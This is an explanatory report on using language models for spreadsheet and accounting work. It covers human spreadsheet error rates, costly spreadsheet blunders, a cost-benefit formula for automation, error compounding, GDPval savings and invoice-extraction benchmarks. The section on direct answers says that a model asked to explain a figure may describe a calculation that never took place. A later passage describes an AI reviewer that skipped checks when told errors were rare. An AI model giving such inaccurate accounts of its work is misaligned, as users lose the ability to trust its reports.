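# AI automation of spreadsheet and back-office work: where it adds value and where it creates errors

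## Spreadsheets, back-office work and the ways AI is used in them

Back-office work is the internal work that keeps a firm running, such as bookkeeping, invoicing, paying suppliers, reporting and keeping records. It occupies whole departments in a large firm, and much of it involves workbooks, the files of spreadsheet programs such as Excel. A workbook has one or more sheets of cells, each holding a value or a formula that computes a value from other cells. Firms now use language models, AI systems that produce text, formulas and computer code from written instructions, for parts of this work. Both models and people make mistakes in it. Researchers have counted people's spreadsheet mistakes since the 1980s, which gives a baseline for judging the models.

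### Why so much of the work runs through workbooks

A large firm keeps its official records of orders, payments, stock and accounts in an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system. The general ledger, usually part of this system, is the central record of the firm's transactions, sorted into accounts. These systems are deliberately rigid. They accept only certain fields from certain people, and adding a report or column can mean asking the IT department and waiting.

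Workbooks have no such controls, so staff use them to fill the gaps between systems. To reconcile an account, an accountant downloads one table from the ledger and another from the bank, lines them up in Excel and explains every difference. The accountant then enters the corrections in the ledger by hand and puts the totals in a report for management. Staff repeat this for each account at the month-end close, when they complete and check the month's accounts before reporting them.

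The test file in *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010) is modelled on a real workbook from CWS, a retail business. Staff used the original to produce quick turnover reports whenever the accounting software failed. They typed the latest turnover into one sheet and loaded the previous week's download from the accounting system into a second, and a third sheet combined the two into the report. Copying figures between systems can introduce errors. The fund manager Fidelity once had to explain to shareholders why a dividend estimate was out by $2.6 billion. The company's president wrote in a letter, reprinted in NYSSCPA's *Scary Stories for CPAs* (2019), that the fund's financial records had been correct throughout, but a tax accountant had left off the minus sign when copying a $1.3 billion loss from them into a separate spreadsheet.

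There are many such files, and many stay in use after serving their original purpose. In a survey of spreadsheet users by Dartmouth College's Tuck School of Business, 31% said that a number of people used their workbooks, and 16% said that their workbooks often became permanent assets. About 17% said they never tested the models that they or others built, and 24% said they always did.

### Five cells

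Most problems in a workbook arise because its formulas depend on one another. One example is a small profit calculation with two typed inputs and three formulas.

| Cell | Contents | First quarter | Second quarter, correct | Second quarter, with 300,000 typed into B3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 Revenue | typed | 500,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| B2 Cost as a share of revenue | typed | 60% | 60% | 60% |
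| B3 Cost | `=B1*B2` | 300,000 | 360,000 | 300,000 |
| B4 Profit | `=B1-B3` | 200,000 | 240,000 | 300,000 |
| B5 Margin | `=B4/B1` | 40% | 40% | 50% |

Suppose that in the first quarter someone types 300,000 over the formula in B3, perhaps to freeze the figure for a meeting. Nothing on the screen changes, because 300,000 is the right answer. But B3 now contains a hardcoded number, a typed value where a formula or a link to an input cell should be. When revenue rises to 600,000 in the next quarter, B3 stays at 300,000. The formulas in B4 and B5 are still correct, but both now give wrong results. Profit is 25% too high, and the margin is 50% when it should be 40%. This is a silent error, a wrong result that looks normal and triggers no warning in Excel.

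Researchers disagree about whether the first-quarter file already contained an error, and published error rates depend on the answer. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) sets out the usual distinction between a quantitative error, which makes a number wrong in the current version, and a qualitative error, a risky practice that may make a number wrong later. The typed 300,000 is a qualitative error in the first quarter and becomes a quantitative one in the second, even though nobody has changed it.

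### How often people get workbooks wrong

The most quoted figures come from Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii, who has collected spreadsheet error studies since the 1990s. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) combined 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people, each working alone, built workbooks for various set tasks. On average, they made errors in 3.9% of cells. Programmers make errors at a similar rate; large collections of code inspections in industry found faults in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines.

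Experience reduces spreadsheet errors less than might be expected. In one of the experiments listed in *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), MBA students with at least 250 hours of spreadsheet development experience had error rates that did not differ significantly from those of undergraduates. Working in groups helped more. In another of the listed experiments, the error rate was 5.6% of cells for people working alone and 1.9% for groups of four.

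A 3.9% error rate becomes a problem when cells depend on one another. If each formula has a probability *p* of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one error among *n* formulas is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 3.9%, that is about 63% for 25 formulas and 98% for 100. Real workbooks are bigger. Panko cites a collection of 9,120 workbooks with formulas from the energy company Enron, which together held over 20 million formula cells, although many of those were copies of one another. By this arithmetic, nearly every large workbook should contain an error, and Panko's second table appears to support that. Inspectors, most of them from commercial auditing firms, found errors in 94% of 85 workbooks that companies were using.

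The most careful field count gives a lower error rate per cell. Powell, Baker and Lawson (2008), in *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models*, examined 50 working files with a written procedure and two auditing programs. They found errors in 47 of the files and in 4,855 of 270,722 formula cells, or 1.79%. Those cells came from only 483 separate mistakes, about ten cells each, because a wrong formula copied along a row is counted in every cell. Of the 483 mistakes, 182 were hardcoded numbers inside formulas, many of which may have done no harm yet. Excluding such practices lowers the rate from 1.8% to 0.8% of cells.

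The same team then checked suspected errors with the people who built the files, which hardly anyone had done before. In *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008) had two researchers audit each of 25 workbooks from five organisations, take every suspicious cell to its developer, correct the real errors and record how much the results changed. This time they mostly ignored hardcoded numbers. Of 381 issues, 117 were errors, and nine workbooks had none. Forty-seven of the errors had no effect on the results, often because the wrong cell and the right one happened to hold the same value. Most of the rest changed the result by less than 10%, four changed it by more than 100%, and the largest error came to over $100 million.

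| Count | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Panko, 14 laboratory studies | Cells with an error, in workbooks that people built alone for an experiment | 3.9% |
| Panko, 85 inspected workbooks | Workbooks with at least one error, by each inspector's own definition | 94% |
| Powell and colleagues, 50 workbooks | Formula cells with an error, hardcoded numbers included | 1.79% |
| Powell and colleagues, 50 workbooks | Workbooks with at least one such error | 94% |
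| Powell and colleagues, 25 workbooks | Workbooks with at least one error that the developer confirmed | 64% |

The popular claim that "90% of spreadsheets contain errors" comes from figures like the two 94% counts above. It deserves some suspicion because it counts a workbook with one harmless slip the same as one with a nine-figure mistake. A headline on the technology site Slashdot, *Study Finds 94% of Business Spreadsheets Have Critical Errors*, added the word "critical", which neither count supports. Consultants who audit spreadsheets for a living, interviewed by Panko, estimated that roughly 5% had serious errors.

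The underlying studies are also less reliable than a single percentage suggests. Panko gave an average cell error rate of 5.2% in an earlier version of the inspection table. In their literature review, Powell and colleagues traced 70% of the workbooks behind that average to one consultancy, which had recorded the "issues" its auditors raised on first drafts. Developers then revised those drafts six times on average, and fewer than a third of the issues in the 25-workbook study proved to be errors, so 5.2% is probably far too high for finished files. The actuary Louise Pryor points out that published cell error rates run from 0.38% to 21%, and that it is often unclear whether they refer to all cells, cells with formulas or distinct formulas. The top of that range comes from experiments that counted slips as people typed, including those they corrected a moment later.

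Some of the bias runs the other way, toward undercounting errors. The auditors of the 50 workbooks spent an average of 3.25 hours on each, while the inspections in Panko's table took several days. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) raises the possibility that the auditors missed errors, especially the kinds that software cannot flag. They also had no access to the developers and did not count doubtful formulas as errors. In the nine experiments Panko summarizes, human inspectors missed about 40% of errors on average.

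A reasonable estimate for finished workbooks in use, then, is that one or two formula cells in a hundred are wrong, though the rate differs widely between firms. In the 25-workbook study, a small consultancy had five files without a single error, while the auditors found that the files a major financial firm used to calculate tax liabilities in the billions were error-prone and hard to follow. A model that writes 98 correct formulas out of 100 is about as accurate as people. But tests of AI usually report a pass rate, which is the share of tasks on which the output meets every condition set by the graders. A pass rate is comparable to the per-workbook rates, on which people also do badly, and not to a human error rate of 2% per cell.

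### Two mistakes that left the building

In 2003 the Canadian power company TransAlta bid in a New York auction for transmission congestion contracts, which hedge the cost of moving electricity across the grid. TransAlta (2003) later announced that its bidding spreadsheet had contained "mismatched bids", which led it to buy more contracts than it intended, at higher prices, and that it expected to lose US$24 million before tax. The chief executive, Steve Snyder, called it "literally a cut-and-paste error in an Excel spreadsheet" (*Eight of the Worst Spreadsheet Blunders*) and said that staff had missed it in the final sorting and ranking of the bids. According to Treasury & Risk's *Is There Life Without Excel* (2004), TransAlta bought 15 times as many contracts as it had wanted. It could not reverse the purchases. The loss halved its operating earnings for the quarter, and TransAlta closed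 the Maryland office where the mistake had happened.

The Barclays case began with hidden rows in a spreadsheet. Barclays agreed to buy part of Lehman Brothers days after Lehman collapsed in September 2008. At 7:48 p.m. on 18 September, it sent its lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb, a workbook listing the contracts for the deal. The workbook had almost 1,000 rows and more than 24,000 cells, according to IT World Canada's report on the court papers. The law firm had until midnight to turn it into a PDF for the bankruptcy court's website. The workbook also held 179 contracts that Barclays did not want. Someone had marked them "N" and hidden their rows instead of deleting them.

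A first-year lawyer who did not know the spreadsheet had hidden rows resized all the rows at once to make the page readable. According to the lawyer's sworn account, quoted in *Hidden spreadsheet rows hit Barclays with toxic Lehman contracts* (Stokdyk, 2008), this exposed the hidden rows, and the contracts appeared in the PDF without their "N". The file went to the court at 11:37 p.m. *The Case For Sleep* (Above the Law) recounts that the sale closed on 22 September with the wrong list. Nobody caught the mistake until 1 October, and Cleary Gottlieb then had to ask the court to remove the 179 contracts from the deal.

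In both accounts, people moved data or changed its appearance, and the result looked fine. Neither account mentions a faulty formula. Formula audits are poorly suited to finding such errors. Only 6 of the 483 mistakes in the 50-workbook audit were wrong input data, and the same researchers conceded in their later study that an auditor has no practical way to check the data in most workbooks. Yet when other researchers interviewed 45 managers about the errors they had seen, inaccurate data came first. So the human baseline of one or two per cent leaves out much of the copying and pasting between systems, which is the sort of chore that firms give to software.

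### Macros, software robots and language models

Firms automated that chore long before language models. A macro is a series of spreadsheet commands that a user records or writes once and then runs with a click. Robotic process automation, or RPA, works across programs, using a software "robot" to repeat the fixed steps a clerk would take on screen, such as opening an invoice, copying the amount, pasting it into the payment form and pressing save.

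Both have the advantage of doing the same thing every time, so anyone who can read the script can see what the program will do with the next invoice. But if a supplier moves the total to another line, the robot either stops or copies whatever is now in the old place and continues with the remaining invoices. Someone has to foresee each variation and write a rule for it.

A language model does not need a separate rule for each layout. It can find the total on an invoice in a format nobody prepared it for, or follow an instruction such as "group these expenses by project". Unlike a fixed script, it can give a different output for the same request on another day, and its wrong outputs are usually as well written as its right ones. Models and scripts also work well together. For example, a firm may use a model to read an invoice and a script to post it.

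### Four ways to use a model

The model's role in the work matters a great deal. Suppose an accountant has a list of 620 unpaid invoices, with due dates in column B and amounts in column C, and wants the total amount more than 60 days overdue as of the date in cell F1.

The accountant can paste the list into a chat window and ask for the total. Here the model produces the answer itself, say 41,300. (Microsoft's COPILOT function brings this use into the cells of a workbook.) Or the accountant can ask for a formula, and the model might write:

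`=SUMIFS(C2:C501, B2:B501, "<"&(F1-60))`

Excel then calculates the total. This formula is wrong because it stops at row 501, while the invoices run to row 621. Anyone who reads it can see the error and fix it in a few seconds. An accountant could also test it on five invoices with a known total, or enter last month's date and compare the result with last month's report. The formula gives the same output for the same inputs every time, and the total updates when an invoice changes. Code that the model writes in a language such as Python has the same advantages if someone keeps the code and the data it ran on.

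The bare 41,300 offers none of this. A model that answers directly generates the figure piece by piece, as it generates any other text, and leaves no record of which rows went into it. If the accountant asks again and gets a different answer, at least one is wrong, but if the answers match, both may have missed the same invoices. If asked to explain the figure, the model generates more text, which may describe a sensible calculation that never took place. The only real check is to do the sum another way, so the accountant might as well have asked for the formula. Once somebody pastes the figure into a report, it is also a hardcoded number, like the 300,000 in B3. Some chat products, however, write and run code out of sight and show only the result. If the user can open that code, they can check how the answer was calculated.

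Some tasks cannot be done with a formula. For example, classifying the expense "taxi, client dinner, Leeds" as travel or entertainment requires interpreting the description, and the model's direct answer may be the only way to automate that. A firm can still compare a sample of the model's answers with decisions by its own staff.

In the third use, the model edits the workbook as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with tools such as code, files and applications. The software that supplies the tools and instructions is called the harness; an Excel add-in is one example. When the accountant asks for an overdue-invoice report, the agent adds a sheet, writes thirty formulas and perhaps changes a few existing ones. The accountant can read and recalculate the new formulas like any others, but there are many to check. The accountant also has to find out what the agent changed elsewhere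 in the file, including any formulas it replaced with typed values.

In the fourth use, the model acts in an ERP system by posting an entry to the ledger, changing a supplier's bank details or releasing a payment. A mistake in a workbook can stay there until somebody finds it, and TransAlta's bids were only figures in a spreadsheet until the company submitted them. But once a payment leaves the firm, getting the money back may depend on whoever received it.

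## Working out whether a task is worth automating

Automating a task saves staff time, uses some of it up again on checking and correction, and changes the number of mistakes that get through. A firm can put all of these in dollars per item, where an item might be an invoice, an expense claim or a whole report:

Net gain per item = w(Th − Ta − Tc − e·d·Tr) − (e(1 − d) − h)L

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented example |
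|---|---|---|
| w | Cost of a minute of staff time | $0.80 |
| Th | Minutes to do the item by hand | 6 |
| Ta | Minutes to instruct the AI | 0.2 |
| Tc | Minutes to check the AI's output | 1 |
| Tr | Minutes to redo an item when checking finds an error | 10 |
| e | The AI's error rate | 3% |
| d | Detection rate, the share of the AI's errors that checking finds | 80% or 50% |
| h | Rate of human errors that nobody catches | 0.5% |
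| L | Average loss from one uncaught error | varies |

The first half of the formula is the value of the time saved. Instead of spending Th minutes on each item, staff spend Ta and Tc, plus Tr on the fraction e·d of items in which checking finds an error. The second half is the cost of any extra mistakes. Checking misses a share 1 − d of the AI's errors, so a fraction e(1 − d) of items go out wrong, compared with h when people did the work. The formula leaves out the cost of setting up the automation. It also leaves out the time people spend correcting their own errors, which makes manual work look a little cheaper than it is.

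### Why the detection rate matters so much

Suppose the items are invoices, with the invented values in the table. At a detection rate of 80%, automation saves 4.56 minutes per invoice, worth $3.65, but lets through one more error per thousand invoices than people did. It therefore saves money overall if an uncaught error costs less than about $3,650. At a detection rate of 50%, that limit falls to about $370.

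| Checking | Value of time saved per invoice | Uncaught errors per 1,000 invoices, compared with manual work | Automation pays while L is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4.64 | 25 more | $186 |
| Finds 50% of errors | $3.72 | 10 more | $372 |
| Finds 80% of errors | $3.65 | 1 more | $3,648 |
| Finds 90% of errors | $3.62 | 2 fewer | no limit |

The time saved is almost the same in the last three rows, but the number of errors that get through differs. Once d exceeds 1 − h/e, here 83%, the automated process lets through fewer errors than people did. Because 80% is so close to that threshold, the $3,650 limit is sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the human error rate were 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the limit would halve. Few firms know their error rate to a tenth of a percentage point, so it's safer to try several values and treat the result as a rough guide.

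The realistic row depends on the kind of error. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) gives rough detection rates for people checking human work: 85% to 99% for slips such as typing errors, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and close to zero for mistakes in a model's design, such as an omitted cost. So a clerk comparing an invoice total with the original may well do better than 80%, while an accountant reading formulas alone will probably be nearer 50%.

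The detection rate also depends on how much the checker trusts the work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with an AI reviewer and a set of drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer was told the true rate, it looked something up in all 40 reviews, and no wrong figure reached the client. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out wrong. Checking less saved 21 minutes per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes later, on the experiment's assumption that each wrong brief takes up 600 minutes. The reviewer fixed the error every time it looked up a line that exposed one. Human staff may behave differently, but they have the same reason to stop checking when a tool is right 97% of the time.

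Faster checking doesn't make up for poor detection. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews in SNAP, the US food-benefit programme. Halving or doubling the five minutes spent on each AI warning changed the cost of the reviews, but not which errors they could correct. When the success rate of ordinary checks rose from 50% to 80%, both methods that used them met the error target in all 27 jurisdictions.

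The time to redo an item matters much less when errors are rare. In the example, cutting Tr from 10 minutes to 5 saves only about ten cents more per invoice. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses a mathematical model of a worker who decides what to delegate and how carefully to check it. Its results were nearly the same when a repair cost 80% as much as starting again.

### How errors build up

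The error rate e applies to a whole item, which may take many steps. The chance of an error grows with the number of steps, as it does with the number of formulas in a workbook. If each of n independent steps succeeds with probability p, all of them succeed with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, the chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If the invoice in the example needed 20 such steps, e would be about 33% instead of 3%. Automation would save money only if an uncaught error cost less than about $28, even if 80% of errors were detected.

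*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) emphasizes a more hopeful implication of the same equation, that small gains in accuracy per step allow much longer tasks. At 98% accuracy per step, the chance of completing the whole task falls to one half after about 34 steps. At 99%, it falls to one half after about 69. Checks between steps have a similar effect. If an automatic check found nine out of ten errors as they occurred, and the model then fixed them, the success rate per step would rise from 98% to 99.8% and the chance of completing 20 steps from 67% to 96%.

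At 98% accuracy per formula, a workbook with 100 formulas has two errors on average and only a 13% chance of having none. According to Panko, many people believe that a 5% error rate per formula means a 15% or 20% chance of an error somewhere in the file, but the chance is already 40% with ten formulas.

Panko applies the rule only to "root" formulas, those written rather than copied, because copies are not independent. Suppose the 100 formulas are ten originals, each filled across ten cells. The chance of at least one error drops from 87% to 18%, but each mistake produces ten wrong cells, so the average is still two wrong cells per workbook. Automated data entry can also repeat a single mistake many times. A model that misreads one supplier's date format may book all 300 of that supplier's invoices in the wrong month. The average error rate over a year might look fine, but the firm would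 have to deal with the errors all at once.

Errors also stop being independent when an agent can recover from a mistake or build on it. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long chains of software tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the individual tasks. If errors were independent, it would pass about 35% of chains of 20. It passed 72.7%, partly because the grading skipped some intermediate checks. By contrast, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may explain some of that drop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law".

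Multiplying the success rates of the steps seems best used as a first estimate for an untested process and a benchmark for a tested one. As *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out, an agent that completes 80% of single repairs should complete four in a row only 41% of the time, so a low score on a long task doesn't by itself show that the agent gets worse as it goes on. When deciding whether to automate real work, a firm should measure the error rate of the finished items.

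### OpenAI's estimate of the savings

The best-known estimate based on measured times comes from OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including work on spreadsheets, documents and presentations. Models attempted 220 of the tasks, and other experts compared the results with the professionals' own work without knowing which was which. On average, doing a task by hand took 404 minutes and cost $361, while reviewing a model's version took 109 minutes and cost $86.

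In the paper's main scenario for a single attempt, an expert reviews the model's work and does the whole task by hand if the work isn't good enough. The expected time is the model's running time, plus the review time, plus the manual time multiplied by the chance of failure. GPT-5's work won 39% of comparisons, so the expected time is roughly 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes, which is 1.12 times as fast as an expert working alone. In the last column below, the expert keeps asking for new versions until one is good enough.

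| Model | Win rate | Speed-up without review | Speed-up with one attempt | Speed-up with repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 times | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 times | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 times | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5's cost savings also shrink once review is included. It was 474 times cheaper than an expert without review, but with review it was only 1.18 times cheaper with one attempt and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated attempts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) reported that the models were roughly a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts, but noted that this left out the human work involved. Because reviewing takes more than a quarter as long as doing the task, a model has to win about 28% of the time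 to break even. GPT-4o fell well short, so using it would have slowed the experts down.

These estimates assume that the reviewer recognises every failure. They also leave out the cost of mistakes that get through, which Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge for catastrophic ones. Experts who rated a sample of GPT-5's failures marked about 3% as catastrophic, a category that included dangerously wrong advice. That would be about one in 55 of all tasks. If review missed half of these catastrophic mistakes, the average saving of $54 per task would disappear once each one it missed cost about $6,000, assuming that human experts never made such mistakes.

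Other assumptions understate the time the model saves. The most common rating for GPT-5's failures was "acceptable but subpar", and few firms would spend another 404 minutes replacing acceptable work. The paper also leaves out the time supervisors spend reviewing human work.

Newer models do much better on the test. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported that the model won or tied against experts 70.9% of the time, and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reported 84.9%. The GPT‑5.2 announcement also said the model worked more than 11 times as fast as professionals at under 1% of the cost, again without counting review. By July, *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed scores on a variant of the test that ranks models against one another, and those scores can't be used in the savings formula. None of the three announcements repeats the calculation with review and rework included.

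As a rough update, the formula gives a speed-up of about 2.4 times with an 84.9% success rate and the review time from 2025, ignoring the model's running time. Even a model that never failed would give a speed-up of only 3.7 times, because somebody would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each task. Further large savings would have to come from faster review or from reviewing only some of the work.

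OpenAI's advice to finance chiefs, *A scorecard for the AI age* (2026), recommends dividing everything spent on a task, including employee time, review, retries and rework, by the number of results that met the required standard. This is a sensible measure of the first half of the net-gain formula, but it has a gap in the second half because an error that nobody notices counts as a success.

### Which tasks favour automation

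High volume helps because the firm can spread the set-up cost over more items. In the invoice example, with 80% detection and a loss of $100 per uncaught error, the net gain is about $3.55 per invoice, so a $20,000 set-up would pay for itself after about 5,600 invoices. High volume also makes it easier to learn the real error rate. In a trial of only 100 invoices, a system that gets 1% of invoices wrong would have a 37% chance of making no mistakes.

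How quickly the output can be checked matters just as much. An accountant can check hundreds of the month's entries against a bank statement with one comparison of totals, but this won't show that a payment went to the wrong expense account. To catch that, someone may have to read the receipt and choose the account again. If checking an item takes nearly as long as doing it, automation saves little time, however accurate the model is.

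Both error rates matter less when L, the average loss per uncaught error, is small. But a typical error can be a poor guide to the average. If 999 out of 1,000 uncaught errors cost nothing and the other costs $1 million, L is $1,000. At that level, automating the invoice process would still save money if 80% of errors were caught, but not if only 50% were. So a task whose errors are usually harmless, such as copying figures into a bid or a tax calculation, may be a poor candidate for automation.

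Reversible actions keep losses small because people have time to find a mistake before it does harm. An accountant can delete a draft journal entry or go back to yesterday's copy of a workbook, but may not be able to recover a payment. The firm can often divide the task just before the step that is hard to undo. For example, the model reads the invoices and prepares the payment file, and an employee compares the bank details and total with the firm's records before releasing the money.

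## Entering, coding and reconciling transactions

Most entries in a firm's ledger start with a document from outside the firm, such as a supplier's invoice, an expense receipt or a bank statement. Staff read the document, work out how it affects the accounts and record it. Language models can now do much of this work, but their mistakes can be hard to spot because an entry can add up and still be wrong.

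### From the PDF to the ledger

Suppose a factory receives a two-page PDF invoice from a supplier of safety equipment. Its number is 2291 and its date is 03/04/2026.

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| 5,000 pairs of gloves at $0.48 | $2,400 |
| Delivery | $150 |
| Credit for returned goggles | ($180) |
| Total due | $2,370 |

Software first has to extract the supplier, invoice number, date, line items and total from the page. Older tools use optical character recognition (OCR), which converts a picture of text into characters, and a template showing where each supplier puts each field. A language model needs no template and can work from much less orderly material. The accountancy body ICAEW suggests in *How GenAI can save you time during the accounting cycle* that a model could search emails for purchases that need recording, and a person could then quickly check the results.

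If the model misses the credit because it is on the second page, the lines add up to $2,550. If it misses the parentheses, which accountants use to mark a negative number, the lines add up to $2,730. A simple program can catch both errors by adding up the lines and comparing the result with the printed total. The size of the difference can help identify the error, since a wrong sign always produces a difference of twice the amount, here $360. But if the model fills in a total that fits the lines it extracted, instead of copying the printed one, the program won't catch either error.

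Next, the firm checks that it ordered the goods and received them. The factory ordered 50 boxes of gloves and the invoice is for 5,000 pairs, so a fixed rule that compares the two numbers will stop the invoice. A model can infer that each box holds 100 pairs and let the invoice through. But if the boxes hold only 80 pairs, the supplier has billed for 1,000 pairs too many, and the model could approve the overcharge. The pack size should therefore come from the order or the price list, never from the model's guess.

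Duplicate invoices cause similar trouble. If a supplier sends a reminder with a copy numbered "INV-2291" instead of "2291", a rule that looks for identical invoice numbers treats the copy as a new invoice. A model is more likely to recognise the copy, but it may also discard a genuine invoice, such as this month's rent, because it looks like last month's.

Somebody then has to choose an account, which accountants call coding the transaction. Gloves for the factory's own workers are an expense, but gloves the firm will resell are stock and shouldn't reduce profit until they are sold. Fixed rules usually code by supplier, which works badly when the firm buys both stock and items for its own use from the same supplier. A model can use the description and past entries, but the description here is just "gloves", and perhaps only the person who ordered them knows what they are for. The model will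 still choose a plausible account, which may be wrong.

Posting the entry adds another safeguard, separate from the firm's decision about whether a model may post entries or release payments itself. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction in at least two accounts, with total debits equal to total credits. For this invoice, the debits are $2,400 for gloves and $150 for delivery, and the credits are $180 for the goggles and $2,370 owed to the supplier. Each side totals $2,550. Ledger software can reject an entry whose sides differ, but it cannot detect whether the accounts are correct.

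| Error | Does the entry still add up? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Credit line missed | No, the lines come to $2,550 | The printed total |
| Credit read as a charge | No, the lines come to $2,730 | The printed total |
| Box of 80 pairs taken for a box of 100 | Yes | The order or price list |
| Reminder copy entered as a second invoice | Yes | The supplier's earlier invoices |
| 3 April read as 4 March | Yes | The delivery record |
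| Gloves for resale booked as an expense | Yes | The person who ordered them |

Gould argues in *Is AI being asked to solve the wrong problems?* that most accounting is "calculator work" that needs certainty, and that bigger models are a poor remedy for badly organised data. That's a good argument for leaving the sums and exact comparisons in the table to ordinary software. It is less convincing for coding, where a rule written in advance can't identify which gloves are for sale either.

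Reconciliation comes later, when the accountant compares the ledger with the bank statement. Fixed rules pair a payment with an invoice of the same amount, but they fail when one payment covers several invoices. A model can propose which invoices the payment covers, but an exact match may be a coincidence. Suppose a customer has 25 unpaid invoices averaging $2,500. There are more than 33 million ways to combine them but only 6.25 million possible totals in whole cents, so on average about five combinations produce each total. The customer's list of the invoices it paid is much better evidence than a matching total.

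At the month-end close, accountants add costs for which no invoice has arrived. If gloves arrive in March and the invoice in April, the March accounts need an estimate of the cost, called an accrual. Searching delivery records and emails for missing costs is tedious work that suits a language model. But when the invoice arrives, somebody has to cancel the estimate. Otherwise the firm counts the cost twice, once in each month, and checking that the entries balance won't reveal the error.

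### Sending doubtful items to a person

Checking every invoice would use up much of the time that automation saves. Many systems therefore attach a confidence score to each suggestion, post the items that score above a threshold and send the rest to a person. Whether this works depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones and on what the person does with the doubtful items.

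Suppose a model codes 1,000 invoices and gets 53 wrong. It gets 7 wrong among the 700 invoices that score 95% or more, 16 among the 200 that score between 80% and 95%, and 30 among the 100 that score below 80%.

| Rule | Invoices a person reviews | Errors posted without review | Errors left if reviewers find 80% | Errors left if reviewers find 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post everything | 0 | 53 | 53 | 53 |
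| Review scores below 80% | 100 | 23 | 29 | 47 |
| Review scores below 95% | 300 | 7 | 16 | 44 |
| Review everything | 1,000 | 0 | 11 | 42 |

Good reviewers find 24 errors in the 100 invoices in the lowest group, about 13 in the 200 in the middle group and fewer than 6 in the 700 in the top group. If a review takes two minutes at $0.80 a minute, each error found costs about $7 in the lowest group, $25 in the middle group and $200 in the top group. Reviewing the top group therefore makes sense only if an uncaught error there costs more than about $200 on average. A firm can apply the same test to each invoice, which usually means a stricter threshold for large amounts.

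The threshold hardly matters when the reviewers are poor. Even if they check all 1,000 invoices, 42 errors remain, far more than good reviewers leave after checking 300.

A model may not be right 95% of the time when it gives a confidence score of 95%. The firm has to check by comparing the model's past choices at each score with the accounts its own staff consider correct, and check again when the model or the mix of suppliers changes. A threshold also won't catch mistakes that get high scores, such as when the model misreads the date format on every invoice from one supplier and scores each reading at 99%.

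### Finding figures in longer documents

An invoice has only a few figures on a page or two, but staff also need figures from contracts, annual reports and old statements, where finding the right number is much of the work. The data company Databricks built *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) to test AI agents on this. It has 133 questions about the US Treasury Bulletins, an archive going back to 1939 with 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. The issues from before 1996 are scans. Databricks removed the hidden text layer that many of the PDFs contained, so the agents had to extract the text themselves. It counted an answer as correct only if the number was exact.

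Given the whole archive as PDFs, the agent using Claude Opus 4.6 answered 48.1% of the questions correctly, compared with 36.1% for GPT-5.4 and 18.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Databricks then made the task easier in stages, which helps show where the errors came from. Converting the PDFs to clean text in advance, with Databricks' own software, raised the best score to 56.4%. When the agents received only the relevant pages, already converted, the best score was 66.9%. Even then, the agents sometimes rounded too early, used the wrong formula or took a number from the wrong row or column.

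The Treasury often revised figures in later issues, but the agents tended to stop at the first plausible value, even when the instructions asked for the latest one. They also picked figures that measured something slightly different from what the question asked for. Many of the failures on the original PDFs came from misaligned tables and misread digits. When a misread number goes into a correct formula, the result is wrong but nothing flags the error.

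People did worse than the agents on the same kind of question. Three annotators who had helped write the test tried 30 questions from a larger set that included easier ones, skipping any they had written or reviewed. With the full archive, they averaged 34.6% and took 31.4 minutes per question. The agents averaged 50.0% in 15.4 minutes, and 56.7% in 3.5 minutes with converted text. Even when given the right pages, the people scored only 51.1%. They chose similar but wrong figures, gave answers in trillions instead of millions, and made typing mistakes such as 0.8525 for 0.88525. The agents never made typing mistakes because they passed numbers between programs without retyping them.

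*AGORA* (2026), a set of questions about workplace documents, had the opposite result. On a sample of 40 questions, graduate researchers got 82.5% right and the best model got 60.0%. One likely reason is that the researchers could search the documents as text with the same tool the models had, whereas the *OfficeQA Pro* annotators looked through PDFs sorted by decade. Both human samples were small, and neither consisted of accountants working on their own firm's files, so these results don't establish whether people or models are generally better at this.

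Newer models have improved on the original scores, but not by much. In May, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported a score of 50% for GPT-5.5. Bozhinov, in *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA*, puts Claude Fable 5 at 57.90% and the system from Parsewise, Bozhinov's own company, at 58.65%, a difference of one question. Bozhinov also disputes 15 of the 133 official answers. Parsewise has an interest in that claim, but if the claim is right, a system that made no mistakes would score only 89%.

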